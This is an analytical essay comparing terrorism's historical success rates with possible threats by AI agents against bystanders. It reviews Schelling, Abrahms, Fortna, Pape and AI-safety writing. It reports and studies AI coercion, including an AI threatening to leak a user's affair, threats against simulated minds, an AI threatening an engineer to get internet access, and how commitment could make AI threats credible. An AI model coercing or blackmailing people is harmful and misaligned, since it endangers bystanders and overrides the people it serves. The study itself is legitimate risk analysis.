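# Whether AI agents that threaten bystanders would fail as terrorists have

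## What it means to coerce someone by threatening bystanders

Coercion means getting someone to act by threatening harm if they do not. When a robber points a gun at a man and demands his wallet, the person threatened is also the person who decides whether to comply. Terrorists usually threaten one group to influence another. Militants who kill shoppers in a market to make a government withdraw its troops expect the government to act to protect other civilians from further attacks.

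Terrorist campaigns have rarely won what they demanded. Scholars attribute these failures to four causes: governments and publics harden under attack, they infer that the attackers' aims have no limit, they believe neither the attackers' threats nor their promises, and militants are weak. All four explanations are based on how human groups behave. An AI agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software instead of only answering questions, could also threaten people who have no say in whether its demand is met. Which of the four causes would apply to it is unclear. Most of the terms for working that out are decades old and come from the study of war.

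### Coercer, target and bystander

The *coercer* makes the demand and the threat. The *target* must decide whether to give in. A *bystander* is a third party who would suffer the threatened harm but does not make that decision.

The economist Thomas Schelling describes an example in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the first chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966). In 1847 an American army under General Scott shelled the Mexican city of Vera Cruz. After forty-eight hours the foreign consuls in the city asked for a truce so that women, children and neutrals could leave. Scott refused, and added that his troops would fire on anyone who tried to get out, soldier or civilian. He kept them in danger because he was counting on the "internal pressure" to help bring about a surrender. Scott was the coercer, the authorities who could surrender the city were the target, and the families and foreigners were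 bystanders.

The target of coercion need not be a government. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) expect that AI systems might coerce people directly, for instance by threatening to reveal private information, or might coerce other AI systems that act on people's behalf, for instance by hacking a system to limit its resources. Some AI coercion involves no bystander. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on AI agents that enlist humans in crimes, cites an experiment in which an AI system threatened to leak information about a user's affair. The user faced both the threatened harm and the choice of whether to comply, as the man with the wallet did.

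Threatening one party to make another comply poses a different problem for the coercer than threatening the target directly. A man threatened with death for his wallet already cares whether he dies, but a threat to kill shoppers gives a government a reason to comply only if it cares about them or answers to someone who does.

### Force, threat and assurance

Schelling distinguishes coercion, which is making someone hand a thing over, from brute force, which is simply taking it. Brute force depends on how strong the opponent is, while coercion depends on what the opponent wants and fears. He illustrates the difference with two policies that historians attribute to Genghis Khan. Early in his career, the Khan exterminated the peoples he defeated because he thought they could never become friends. He demanded nothing of them, so this was brute force. Later he made captives (women, children, aged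 fathers, favorite sons) march ahead of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. These captives were bystanders in the sense used here, and they were useful to him only because the defenders had to choose between killing them and not resisting.

The same act can be force or coercion, depending on its purpose. Jailing criminals to keep them off the streets is force, and it succeeds when many are behind bars. If the purpose is to frighten people out of crime, jail is coercion, and success means that few people end up there. An AI agent that empties a bank account or takes over a computer is also using force. Whether anyone believes what it says matters only when it needs someone else to act.

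A coercer therefore does best when it doesn't have to carry out the threat. A kidnapper who returns a victim unharmed for a ransom has succeeded completely. Harm already done gives the target no reason to comply, except as evidence that more will follow. Schelling argues that the political target of the Hiroshima bomb was the survivors in Tokyo, not the people it hit. *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction for practitioners, summarizes his view that such conflicts are a kind of violent communication about intentions and commitment, and adds that few military officers like to see killing and dying that way.

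Communication of this sort needs an *assurance* as well as a threat, though people tend to forget it. The assurance is the coercer's promise that if the target gives in, the harm will not follow and no further demand will come. Schelling points out in *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, that "One more step and I shoot" works only if the listener also hears "And if you stop I won't." Without that promise, the target may as well refuse, since they can expect the harm either way.

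How hard it is to give an assurance depends on what the coercer wants. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which aims to keep someone from starting something, from what he calls compellence, which aims to make someone act. In deterrence, the assurance is confirmed over time as the other side stays back and nobody shoots. In compellence, a coercer who says "Move back a mile and I won't shoot" must also promise not to try for a second mile, and has little to show for that promise in advance except, perhaps, a long record of keeping its word. The demand is often vague as well. "Go back", unlike "Stop where you are", doesn't specify how far. Schelling notes that ordinary blackmailers have the same trouble with their assurances.

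Terrorists mostly make compellent demands, which require the target to do something, such as withdraw or release prisoners. They therefore need to promise the target that if it complies, they will spare the bystanders this time and not make further threats later.

In coercion, a bargain also requires that the coercer gain much less from the harm itself than from what the target could do for it. If the coercer would enjoy the harm or needs it for another purpose, the target has no reason to think that giving in will prevent it.

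### How a bystander's harm reaches the target

A bystander's suffering can affect the target's decision in three ways. The first is through public pressure on the officials who can end the danger, from people who fear that they or their relatives will be next. Scott relied on this. It works only if the public knows about the threat and the officials depend on that public.

A threat to a bystander works most simply through sympathy. The target cares what happens to the bystander, as a parent who pays a kidnapper cares about the child, and no one else needs to know about the threat. Legal duty can also put pressure on a target, whatever he feels about the people threatened, because a minister or company director may have to answer in court for failing to protect them. But the law can also discourage giving in, since a state may forbid its officials to pay ransoms.

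Attacks can do a lot of harm to bystanders and still put very little pressure on the person who decides. During the bombing of London in 1940, Churchill worried that Londoners might panic. Schelling describes the bombs as pure violence to people in the streets, but a cause of inefficiency to the government, because they disrupted transport and made people late for work or afraid to go. The fear of a few casualties was not going to coerce Churchill.

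Bystanders may also matter to parties other than the target. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats benefit those who make them, suggests that threatening something many agents value could become less attractive if those agents can retaliate together. A coercer who looks for bystanders the target cares about may well pick ones many others care about too.

### An AI example: threats against simulated minds

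In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the name *mind crime* for an AI's mistreatment of morally significant computations within itself. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of the chapter by Katja Grace, gives the example of an AI that simulates humans to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. It also lists blackmail as a reason an AI might simulate such creatures. The AI would tell an outside party, perhaps a government or another AI, that the simulated people will suffer unless that party complies.

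When an AI threatens to make simulated people suffer, the AI is the coercer and the simulated people are the bystanders. Unlike a kidnapper, who has to find and hold a victim, the AI would create the bystanders itself, and their number would depend on computing power. The target could not rescue them, and could not easily tell whether they were suffering or whether the suffering had stopped after it gave in.

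Simulated people do not vote and have no relatives outside the machine, so a threat against them would have to work almost entirely through sympathy, which depends on a belief that simulations can suffer. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader doubted that mind crime belonged among Bostrom's catastrophic failures, because it does not stop actual humans from going about their lives. A target who cared only about actual humans would ignore the threat, but one who took the suffering of simulated minds as seriously as any other might be very exposed to it.

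### A rule for when the target gives in

A simple rule can combine these pieces. The rule is this report's illustration, not a finding from the literature, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose the target refuses. The bystanders then suffer a harm of size H with probability p, and the target counts that harm at a weight w, so it expects to lose p·w·H. Suppose instead that it gives in. The harm may still follow, with probability q. The target also pays D, the cost of the demand, and F, the cost of the later demands it can now expect, and it gives up B, the value it places on resisting. Giving in is the smaller loss when

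(p − q) · w · H > D + F + B

The left side is the pressure on the target, and the right side is what the target would lose by conceding. Both p and q are the target's estimates, so a coercer that means to stop gains nothing from that intention if the target thinks it won't.

F and B are easy to leave out. *Factors of extortion scenarios* observes that meeting a demand for $10,000 can cost far more than $10,000, since it encourages others to make threats too. B covers pride and principle, but a target can also raise B on purpose by announcing in public that it will never give in, because it would then lose credibility by giving in later. The essay's example is the American policy of refusing ransom demands from terrorists.

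| Term | Meaning | Militants | A coercer the target believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | chance of harm after a refusal | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| q | chance of harm despite a concession | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| H | harm to bystanders | 10 | 10 |
| w | weight the target gives that harm | 1 | 1 |
| D | cost of the demand | 2 | 2 |
| F | expected cost of later demands | 1 | 1 |
| B | value placed on resisting | 1 | 1 |
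| (p − q)·w·H | pressure | 1 | 9 |
| D + F + B | cost of conceding | 4 | 4 |

The militants threaten a harm of 10, and their target would lose only 4 by giving in. They fail because the target thinks conceding would cut the chance of harm only from 50 to 40 percent, which is too little to justify losing 4. The coercer in the last column threatens the same harm and makes the same demand, but it succeeds because its target thinks the harm is almost certain after a refusal and very unlikely after a concession. That target would still hold out if F and B together came to more than 7.

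The rule above covers only the target's side, but an older model also counts the coercer's costs. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* imagines that Alice and Bob own $10,000 each. Alice can press a button that wipes out everything Bob has, at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. The essay compares three ratios. Alice stands to gain twice what she risks, Bob would lose $1,000 by paying and save $9,000, and the threat would hurt Bob twenty times as much as it would hurt Alice. On this account, extortion works well only when all three ratios favor the coercer, so if the button cost Alice $5,000, the threat would be much less plausible even though Bob's position had not changed. The ratios contain no probabilities, however, and the essay leaves open how credibility fits in. Under the rule, with F and B at zero, Bob should pay only if paying lowers his chance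 of ruin by more than ten percentage points. The threat in this example is also to Bob himself, whereas if it were to a bystander, the pressure on Bob would grow or shrink with w.

Each of the four explanations for terrorism's failures changes a different part of the inequality, and any one of them is enough to turn the concession in the table's last column into a refusal. Hardening raises B because the threat or the harm makes the target more determined to resist, an effect known as *backlash*. The target refuses once B passes 6. A belief that the coercer's aims have no limit raises F, and the target likewise refuses once F passes 6. This belief probably raises q as well, since a target that thinks the coercer wants to destroy its society will expect the harm to continue whatever it concedes. Disbelief lowers p or raises q, and at the militants' values the pressure falls from 9 to 1. Weakness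 mainly lowers H, because a weak coercer can do less damage, and sometimes lowers p, because it may not manage to do any. With H at 4, the pressure is 3.6, just short of what is needed.

A coercer nobody believes might try to compensate by making a bigger threat. In the militants' column, where conceding changes the odds by only a tenth, H would have to rise from 10 to more than 40 before the target gave in, and that assumes the bigger threat wouldn't change B.

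## How often terrorism has achieved its demands

Scholars argued for decades about whether terrorism works before anyone counted how often it had worked. Those who thought it did relied on formal models or a few famous victories. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), the political scientist Max Abrahms took the 28 groups that the US State Department had listed as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001 and compared their stated goals with what they had achieved. The groups had 42 policy objectives in total and achieved three, or 7 percent.

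Hezbollah, a Lebanese Shiite group, achieved two of the three successes. Its attacks drove an international peacekeeping force out of Lebanon in 1984 and the Israeli army out of the south of the country in 2000. The Tamil Tigers, separatists in Sri Lanka who controlled areas on the island's northern and eastern coasts from 1990, achieved the third. To show how low 7 percent is, Abrahms compares it with the success rate of economic sanctions, which most scholars regard as a weak way to change a government's policy. The study of sanctions he considers most authoritative found that they succeeded 34 percent of the time, nearly five times as often.

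The comparison with sanctions is rough, because states have far more to offer and withhold than a militant group does, and few sanctions aim at anything as large as a revolution. But it gives some idea of what an unimpressive method of coercion can achieve.

### How Abrahms counted

Abrahms judged each group by its stated aims and graded the outcomes as total success, partial success, limited success or no success. He counted the first two as successes, the last as a failure and limited success as neither. The limited successes included al-Qaeda's effort to expel the United States from the Persian Gulf and the attempts by Hamas and Islamic Jihad to establish a state in historic Palestine. Counting all the limited successes as successes raises the success rate from 7 to 17 percent.

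He deliberately set several of his other rules in the terrorists' favor. He credits every success to terrorism, even where something else, such as a peace process, may have helped. He also includes successes from before 2001, and he does not penalize groups for attacks that hurt their own cause, as when Israel reoccupied large parts of the West Bank in April 2002 in response to terrorism. The groups also had time to succeed. On average they had been active since 1978, and only four of the 28 were founded after 1990.

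His choice of list may bias the result the other way. Every group on it was still active in 2001, so it leaves out any group that had already won everything it wanted and disbanded. One possible example is the Irgun, a Jewish underground group that fought British rule in Palestine and disbanded in 1948. Some scholars credit its attacks with helping to bring about the British withdrawal. *How Terrorist Groups End*, by Seth Jones and Martin Libicki (2008), partly answers this worry. Jones and Libicki looked at 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006, including many that had ended, and found that only 4 percent had achieved their demands. They thought the suffering of civilians had little to do with those successes.

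Abrahms also excludes campaigns meant solely to obtain money or the release of prisoners, and studies only those meant to change a government's policy. His 7 percent figure therefore doesn't cover kidnapping for ransom or ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's computer files and demand payment to unlock them.

Abrahms accepts that terrorism often wins attention and recognition. Eighteen months after Palestinian terrorists killed eleven Israeli athletes at the 1972 Munich Olympics, the United Nations General Assembly invited the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat to speak. But Abrahms does not count these gains as success, because he treats publicity as a step toward changing policy and asks whether the policy changed.

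### What the groups wanted and whom they attacked

Success varied with the size of the demand. Abrahms distinguishes *limited* aims, meaning territory, from *maximalist* aims, which would transform the target's political system or destroy its society. Groups achieved three of eight limited aims and none of the 22 maximalist aims he counted. He excluded three other maximalist aims, which he graded as limited successes. The remaining nine aims fit neither type. Two Greek groups, for example, wanted their country to break off relations with the United States.

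Abrahms puts more weight on whom the groups attacked. He calls a group *civilian-centric* if it attacked civilian targets more often than military and diplomatic ones. No civilian-centric group achieved any of its objectives. He classifies Hezbollah and the Tamil Tigers as groups that mainly attacked military targets. Abrahms explains the difference by arguing that when a group kills civilians, people in the target country infer that the group wants to destroy their society, whatever it actually demands.

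Sorting his 42 objectives by both aim and target gives the following success rates.

| Aim | Groups that mainly attacked civilians | Groups that mainly attacked military targets |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | 0 of 3 | 3 of 5 |
| Transforming or destroying the target's society | 0 of 18 | 0 of 7 |
| Other | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| All | 0 of 28 | 3 of 14 |

Civilian-centric groups achieved none of their 28 objectives, but 18 of those were maximalist, and groups that attacked soldiers achieved no maximalist objectives either. Only three civilian-centric groups sought territory: al-Qaeda in the Persian Gulf, the Basque separatists of ETA, and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. If the choice of target made no difference and the three successes had fallen at random among the eight territorial aims, all three would have gone to groups that attacked soldiers about 18 percent of the time. These eight cases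 therefore can't establish Abrahms's theory, though it may well be right.

The nine other aims slightly support his argument. Breaking off relations with an ally is a single decision that would leave a country's political system intact, so it is also a limited demand in the ordinary sense, and no group in the sample obtained such a demand. But he classifies groups by the majority of their attacks. The Tamil Tigers also killed many civilians, and the data can't show whether those killings helped them, hurt them or made no difference.

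The small number of cases matters for AI agents because an AI system that threatened people would not necessarily want to overthrow a government. It might want money, computing power or one favorable decision. The historical record is strongest on groups that wanted to remake a society, and it provides much less evidence about those who attack civilians to get something modest.

### Comparing groups that used terrorism with groups that did not

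Abrahms's *The Political Effectiveness of Terrorism Revisited* (2012) examined 125 campaigns by violent groups. The larger sample let him use statistical controls, which means comparing campaigns that are alike in other respects. Campaigns against civilians were again significantly less likely to win concessions from governments than campaigns against military targets. *The effectiveness of terrorism*, an academic overview of this literature, notes that the finding held even after he controlled for the group's fighting capacity, its opponent's capacity and the scale of the group's demands. This is better evidence than the 2006 count because it directly addresses the worry that groups that mainly attack civilians fail only because they ask for too much.

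It still compares groups that governments regard as terrorists with one another. Virginia Page Fortna's *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015) instead compares rebel groups in civil wars that used terrorism with those that did not. She defines terrorism as a systematic campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets, intended to influence a wider audience. Of her 104 groups, 24 used it.

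| Outcome | Predicted probability without terrorism | Predicted probability with terrorism |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiated agreement | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Rebel victory | 3.4% | 0% |

These percentages are predictions from a statistical model that holds other characteristics of the war constant, so they differ from the raw share of wars that ended each way. A rebel group that used terrorism was less than a sixth as likely to reach an agreement with the government. The gap for outright victory is less informative because rebels rarely win outright anyway. If 24 groups each had a 3.4 percent chance of winning, there would be a 44 percent chance that none won, so a prediction of zero doesn't show that terrorism ruined otherwise good prospects.

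Fortna also found that wars in which rebels used terrorism lasted longer. Terrorism may help a group survive while making its political goals harder to reach. The causation could also run the other way, because a long war gives rebels more time to turn to terrorism.

Fortna controls for the rebels' strength relative to the government and for the type of government, because rebels don't take up terrorism at random. Weak groups may resort to it because they cannot beat an army, and they would probably lose whatever they did. Terrorism may also be more common against democracies, which could make peace differently from other governments. How far weakness explains terrorism's overall record is a larger dispute, but it can't easily explain Fortna's result, to the extent that her measure of strength is accurate.

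Controls cannot remove the influence of factors nobody measured. Suppose a government privately decides never to negotiate, and the rebels notice, despair of a settlement and start bombing markets. No agreement follows, and in the data the bombing appears to have prevented one, although the government had ruled it out before the bombing began. To exclude this possibility, a researcher would have to know how willing each government was to compromise before the terrorism started, but governments hide this from both their enemies and researchers.

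In a reply to a critic, Abrahms (2013) points out that laboratory studies, in which researchers control what people are exposed to, also find that terrorism makes people less willing to compromise. The advantage of these studies is that the experimenter decides who reads about an attack, so the results can't reflect the kind of group that chooses terrorism or the kind of government it faces. But the participants are ordinary people giving their opinions, and they don't have to decide whether to withdraw an army.

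### Evidence that terrorism pays

Robert Pape, a political scientist who studied suicide terrorism, is the best-known dissenter. He examined eleven suicide campaigns between 1980 and 2003 and judged that six had led to significant policy changes by the target, a success rate of about 50 percent that he called remarkable. In his 2005 book he counted seven out of thirteen, according to a summary on E-IR, a website about international relations.

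Pape and Abrahms disagree mostly about what counts as a success. Pape counts any significant move in the terrorists' direction, while Abrahms compares the outcome with the group's core demand. Pape counts Israel's partial withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank in 1994 as two successes, but Abrahms objects that the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent during the same period. Pape also counts Israel's release of the Hamas leader Sheikh Ahmed Yassin from prison in 1997. Abrahms weighs that release against hundreds of arrests and assassinations of Palestinian militants. He also objects that ten of the eleven campaigns targeted just three countries, Israel, Sri Lanka and Turkey, with six targeting Israel.

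Abrahms adds that groups which mainly attacked military targets won all the victories in Pape's sample. This is true only if the Palestinian cases don't count as victories, because Abrahms classifies Hamas as a group that mainly attacks civilians. So the claim that attacks on civilians never work depends partly on not counting prisoner releases and partial withdrawals as victories.

If the question is whether Hamas achieved its goals, there are good reasons not to count Israel's release of Yassin as a success. Pape's looser standard, which does count it, seems more useful for judging whether a threat can get a target to concede anything, since the release would have fully satisfied a coercer who wanted nothing else. Even so, Pape's eleven campaigns are too few, and too concentrated in a few conflicts, to support a general success rate of one half.

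#### Talks and concessions in African civil wars

Jakana Thomas's *Rewarding Bad Behavior* (2014) offers stronger evidence for the dissenting side. She thinks the earlier studies looked at outcomes too large and too distant. Governments usually refuse even to meet groups that use terrorism, because a meeting gives them legitimacy and may encourage others to copy them, so getting a government to negotiate is already an achievement. About a third of the groups she studied had explicitly demanded negotiations.

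Thomas collected data on 106 African rebel groups active between 1989 and 2010, 45 of which used terrorism. For every month of fighting, she recorded whether the two sides held formal talks, what the rebels demanded and what the government conceded. She then checked whether terrorist attacks in one month were correlated with talks or concessions in the next.

Thomas found that each additional attack raised the odds of talks in the following month by about 16 percent. These increases compound, so fifteen attacks raise the odds roughly ninefold. In her model, the chance of negotiations was about 30 percent for a group that carried out no attacks and about 88 percent for one that carried out twenty. Governments also made more concessions to groups that attacked more often. To check that these were not all trivial, Thomas separately counted substantial political concessions, leaving out things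 like food, medicine or a change of venue for the talks.

The 88 percent prediction is somewhat uncertain because it relies heavily on a few violent months. Rebel groups in Thomas's data carried out an average of 0.36 successful attacks a month, so twenty in a month is very unusual. Thomas may also have cause and effect reversed. Looking at attacks in the month before the talks makes this less likely, but rebels who hear that talks are coming may step up their attacks to strengthen their position.

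Thomas and Fortna could both be right because they measure different outcomes. A government may make concessions during a war that it never reaches an agreement to end. They also define terrorism differently. Thomas counts attacks on nonmilitary targets in general, including government officials and property, while Fortna's definition requires indiscriminate violence against the public. Targeted attacks might help rebels while indiscriminate ones hurt them, which could produce both results.

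Thomas argues that rebels gain from selective attacks on people who cooperate with the government, but she notes that indiscriminate terrorism can be counterproductive. Selective attacks show civilians that the state cannot protect them, so more of them turn to the rebels for safety. Attacks can also provoke the army into killing civilians indiscriminately, which drives more people away from the government. She describes this happening in Nigeria, where the Islamist group Boko Haram grew after brutal army crackdowns and the government repeatedly offered to negotiate.

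Here the government negotiates because it is losing control of its territory, rather than because it cares about the people under threat. In Schelling's terms, much of the pressure comes from the rebels' growing ability to take what they want by force. An AI agent that threatened civilians from a server would not gain territory or recruits this way, so Thomas's results are weaker evidence for its prospects than they appear.

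#### Terrorism that works for someone else

Coe, Schram and Yoo (2024) argue in *Terrorism Works, for Its Supporters* that a terrorist group can fail while the people who paid for it succeed. They accept that terrorists almost never get what they demand, but think scholars have been asking about the wrong party. Nobody would judge whether war works by whether one infantry division achieved its objectives.

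Their model has three players. The government sets a policy, a base of supporters then decides how much help to give a terrorist organization, and the organization decides whether to attack. The help can be money, weapons, shelter, secrecy or social status. Each player wants a different policy, and the terrorists want the most extreme one. As an invented example, suppose the government wants a policy of 0, the supporters want 3 and the terrorists want 10. The government could offer 2. The terrorists would still be furious, but the supporters might decide that moving from 2 to 3 is not worth another campaign of bombs and reprisals, and stop helping. Without help, in the basic model, the terrorists can't fight on. Terrorism has then failed to win the demand for 10, but policy has moved most of the way to what the supporters wanted.

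The model also explains why moderate people might fund an organization whose goals they dislike. Extremists want victory more, so they will fight for less money and praise. As long as the extremists are unlikely to win, their extremism does their supporters little harm.

Coe and his coauthors test this on Hamas and the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), both of which scholars usually classify as failures. In both cases, they find that the government sometimes changed its policies in ways the group's supporters liked, and that support for violence then fell and attacks dropped sharply. Supporters gave the expected reasons, saying they believed that violence had won the concessions and had to stop if they were to keep them. This evidence is suggestive, but it covers only two conflicts, and it is always hard to show that a government made a concession because of violence rather than some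 other pressure. The claim is also narrower than the title suggests. Coe and his coauthors argue that supporters can extract concessions, but not that the concessions are worth what supporters lose in the campaign.

Terrorism may also benefit people other than a group's backers. Belgioioso, Costalli and Gleditsch argue in *Better the Devil You Know?* that terrorism on the fringe of a protest movement can help moderates who campaign without violence. A government facing both may prefer to deal with the moderates. Abrahms's method would miss this kind of gain too, because he compares each group's demands only with what that group obtained.

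This evidence suggests that governments under threat give way more often than a 7 percent success rate implies, but to moderates rather than to the terrorists themselves. They have that option only if there are moderates whose help the coercer needs. An AI agent that could act without human supporters might leave its target with nobody else to satisfy.

### Threats that leave no attack to record

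All the studies so far look at groups that carried out violence. But if a government gives in to a threat before any attack, the case never enters a database of terrorist attacks. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion caused by recorded cases not being a fair sample of all cases.

An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose militants make 100 threats. Governments meet 60 of the demands at once, so no attacks follow. They refuse the other 40, the militants attack, and the government then gives in in 3 of those cases.

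| | Threats | Demands met | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met at once, with no attack | 60 | 60 | 100% |
| Refused, followed by attacks | 40 | 3 | 7.5% |
| All threats | 100 | 63 | 63% |

The threats worked 63 percent of the time, but a researcher who studies attacks sees only the middle row and concludes that terrorism succeeds 7.5 percent of the time. The researcher's count is correct but leaves out the cases in which the threat was most convincing.

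The basic model by Coe and his coauthors produces an extreme version of this. Everyone in it knows what everyone else wants and can do, so the government can work out in advance how large a concession it needs to make. It makes the concession, the supporters keep their money, and no attack happens, even though terrorism has changed the policy. On this view, real attacks occur because governments and militants are uncertain about each other, and attacks appear in the model when the researchers add uncertainty.

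Abrahms's data could be missing 17 objectives that governments quietly granted, which is not an absurdly large number. Adding them would raise his success rate from 3 in 42 to 20 in 59, about the 34 percent he cites for sanctions.

Some failed threats are missing too, because when a target ignores a threat that nobody believes and nothing happens, there is no attack to record. If the invented example also included 200 empty threats, the success rate would be 63 out of 300, or 21 percent. So the bias could run in either direction, depending on whether there are more quiet surrenders or more ignored bluffs.

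#### Did human militants have many hidden successes?

Secret threats have probably not won many of the demands that Abrahms studied. A threat can be kept secret, but a government can't secretly grant independence to a province, withdraw an army or adopt Islamic law. If states had often done such things under secret threat, there would be many large policy changes that historians struggle to explain. The militants would also have good reason to claim credit, because a reputation for winning attracts recruits and makes the next threat more believable.

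Abrahms's method also partly guards against the problem, because he counts objectives rather than attacks. If Spain had quietly agreed to Basque independence after a private warning from ETA, he would have recorded a success even if no bomb had followed that warning. His count can miss only groups that won without becoming known as terrorists, groups that won and disappeared before 2001, and demands too small to appear among a group's main objectives.

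New groups are unlikely to have won concessions by threats alone. A government has little reason to believe that a group it has never heard of can carry out a threat, and it has a strong reason to refuse, since giving in would invite more threats. Most militants therefore have to attack before anyone takes them seriously, and the data include them once they do.

Hidden successes seem much more plausible for small demands. A company can pay a ransom and tell nobody. A government can release a prisoner and give some other reason, or tell a group through an intermediary that it will leave them alone in one region if they stay out of another. Thomas worked from public sources, so she had to leave out secret negotiations. She suspects that including them would have strengthened her results, since governments that are ashamed to meet terrorists in public should prefer to meet them in private. The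 same embarrassment gives officials a motive to hide concessions. When the demand is for a government *not* to do something, success is nearly impossible to see, because a minister who drops a plan for fear of reprisals may never mention that fear to anyone.

The studies therefore give fairly good evidence that human groups rarely win large political changes by attacking civilians. They give much weaker evidence for any particular success rate when the demand is small and private. The main reason to doubt that militants had many hidden successes is that governments don't believe strangers who have not yet attacked. That reason may not apply to a coercer who could prove its abilities without hurting anyone first, and such a coercer might win most of its concessions in cases researchers can't see.

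## Three views on whether AI agents would do better

How well AI agents would do depends on why human terrorists have such a poor record. The *tactic view* is that threatening innocent people is a bad way to get anything, so an AI agent that tried it would fail too. The *coercer view* is that the militants failed because they were weak, vague and hard to believe, and that AI agents would do much better because they might have none of these faults. The *target view* is that capable targets would prepare for threats, so making them would seldom be worthwhile for anyone.

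Nobody appears to have used terrorism's record directly to predict whether AI agents' threats would succeed. Political scientists who count terrorism's successes write about human groups, and researchers who study threats by AI systems mostly work from game theory. Each of the three views therefore combines published claims with inferences from them.

*Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay by the researcher Tobias Baumann, comes closest to a direct comparison. Baumann asks the same questions about two examples. In the first, terrorists will kill a captured American journalist unless the US government pays $1 million. In the second, an AI wants Bob, an engineer on its own project, to connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world anyway. Paying for the journalist would strengthen the terrorists and invite other groups to demand ransoms,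 so the government may be right to refuse even if it values her life at far more than $1 million. Bob has no such reputation to protect, and the AI may be able to predict him much better than he can predict it. Baumann's hunch is that a superintelligence could make most unprepared people give in. But he reasons from the structure of each case, not from how terrorists have fared, and his terrorists want a ransom, a kind of demand that Abrahms left out of his count.

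Other authors address the question less directly. Jesse Clifton, in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020), suggests case studies of nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets, but not of political terrorism campaigns. He thinks it unclear how much the cases he lists would reveal about dealings between AI systems. Hammond and colleagues mention terrorists twice, both times as people a state might refuse to negotiate with. A commenter on the LessWrong post *only law can prevent extinction* cites the failures of Hamas as evidence that terrorism achieves less than nonviolence, but that argument is about human violence.

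### Why threats by AI systems worry people

Much of the writing on AI threats comes from researchers concerned with *s-risks* (suffering risks), which are possible futures that contain suffering on a vast scale. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, Baumann calls threats one of the most plausible ways such a future could come about. A coercer has reason to threaten the harm its target most wants to avoid, so an AI pressuring someone who cares about suffering might well threaten to cause suffering, for instance to simulated people. Clifton adds that losses from failed bargaining may grow massively as the parties become more capable.

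Terrorism's low success rate doesn't protect bystanders, who suffer when the target refuses and the coercer carries out the threat. Many of the groups in Abrahms's data killed large numbers of people without winning anything. An AI agent could fail just as badly and still cause the suffering these researchers fear, so for them the best outcome is that nobody makes the threat.

Baumann's unanswered questions include whether serious threats are too unlikely to deserve priority, and how much of the harm would come from retaliation rather than extortion.

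### The tactic view

Abrahms concludes that the poor success rate is inherent in terrorism. He draws on social psychology research which found that people tend to explain what others do by their character rather than their circumstances, and to infer others' goals from the effects of their actions. A country under attack sees dead citizens, widespread fear, a shrinking economy and lost civil liberties, and takes these as the attackers' goal, so it sees little point in conceding territory. Abrahms complains that studies of how terrorists signal their strength and resolve tend to ignore whether they successfully communicate what they want. If he is right, an AI agent that proved its power beyond doubt would still not have shown that its aims were limited.

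One objection is that terrorists fail because they are weak. Abrahms answers that anyone who says this accepts his point that terrorists are unlikely to compel a change of policy. His answer is enough for a claim about terrorists, but not for one about AI agents, which might be strong. Virginia Page Fortna's comparison of rebel groups better supports the tactic view because it accounts for how strong the groups were. On this reading, terrorism left weak groups worse off than equally weak groups that didn't use it.

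Neither Abrahms nor Fortna discusses AI, so the rest of the view is inference. The main inference is that people judge an attacker's aims by the harm it does, which is the same whoever causes it. A government whose citizens are dying can decide it has an enemy without knowing whether a person or a program is responsible. An AI agent would also find it harder to correct that impression. Governments know something about a nationalist movement's history and grievances, and they can look at what similar movements did after gaining territory. They have no comparable record of AI agents that stopped making threats once their demands were met.

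Targets may even have a reason to expect more demands. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein repeats a standard argument in AI safety that more power and resources would help an AI system reach whatever goal it has. Targets who accept this may see a modest request for computing power as the first of many.

An agent able to do ten times as much harm as a militant group might then be no closer to winning a concession. In the rule for when a target gives in, more damage raises H, the harm to bystanders. But if the damage also makes the target angrier and more afraid of what comes next, it raises B, the value of resisting, and F, the expected loss from later demands.

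All this depends on human psychology, but the target might be another AI. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, people typically reject unfair splits. Clifton thinks AI systems trained alongside other agents might acquire similar habits, and defenders of the tactic view could use this suggestion to argue that their view applies to AI targets too.

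### The coercer view

Clifton writes about *transformative* AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He expects it to affect how well powerful parties can commit to a course of action, modify themselves or build successors, and model one another. He uses a simple game to show what is at stake in a threat. The coercer chooses whether to commit to a threat, and the target chooses whether to give in to such threats.

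| | Coercer threatens | Coercer does not threaten |
|---|---|---|
| Target's policy is to give in | Target loses 5, coercer gains 5 | Nothing changes |
| Target's policy is to refuse | Target loses 10, coercer loses 2 | Nothing changes |

The coercer loses 2 by carrying out the threat and gains nothing, because the target has already refused. If the coercer can still back out, it will, and a target who realizes this can safely refuse. If the coercer cannot back out, the target must choose between losing 5 and losing 10. According to the coercer view, militants could rarely bind themselves in this way, but AI agents might be able to.

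Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They also suggest that an AI system could become more trustworthy by committing to erase private information, which humans can't reliably do because they can't forget at will. Such a commitment would let an AI blackmailer give its victim an assurance that human blackmailers find hard to offer, though Hammond and colleagues don't apply the idea to blackmail.

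Hammond and colleagues also expect that commitment devices could make it possible to attach credible threats to complicated demands. One could further infer that AI agents would make clearer demands than militants do. Abrahms mentions, for example, the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigades, a Palestinian group that routinely contradicted itself about whether it wanted to destroy Israel or only to establish a state in the West Bank and Gaza Strip. An agent would leave its target much less to guess if it specified what it wanted, by when, and how both sides would know that the target had complied.

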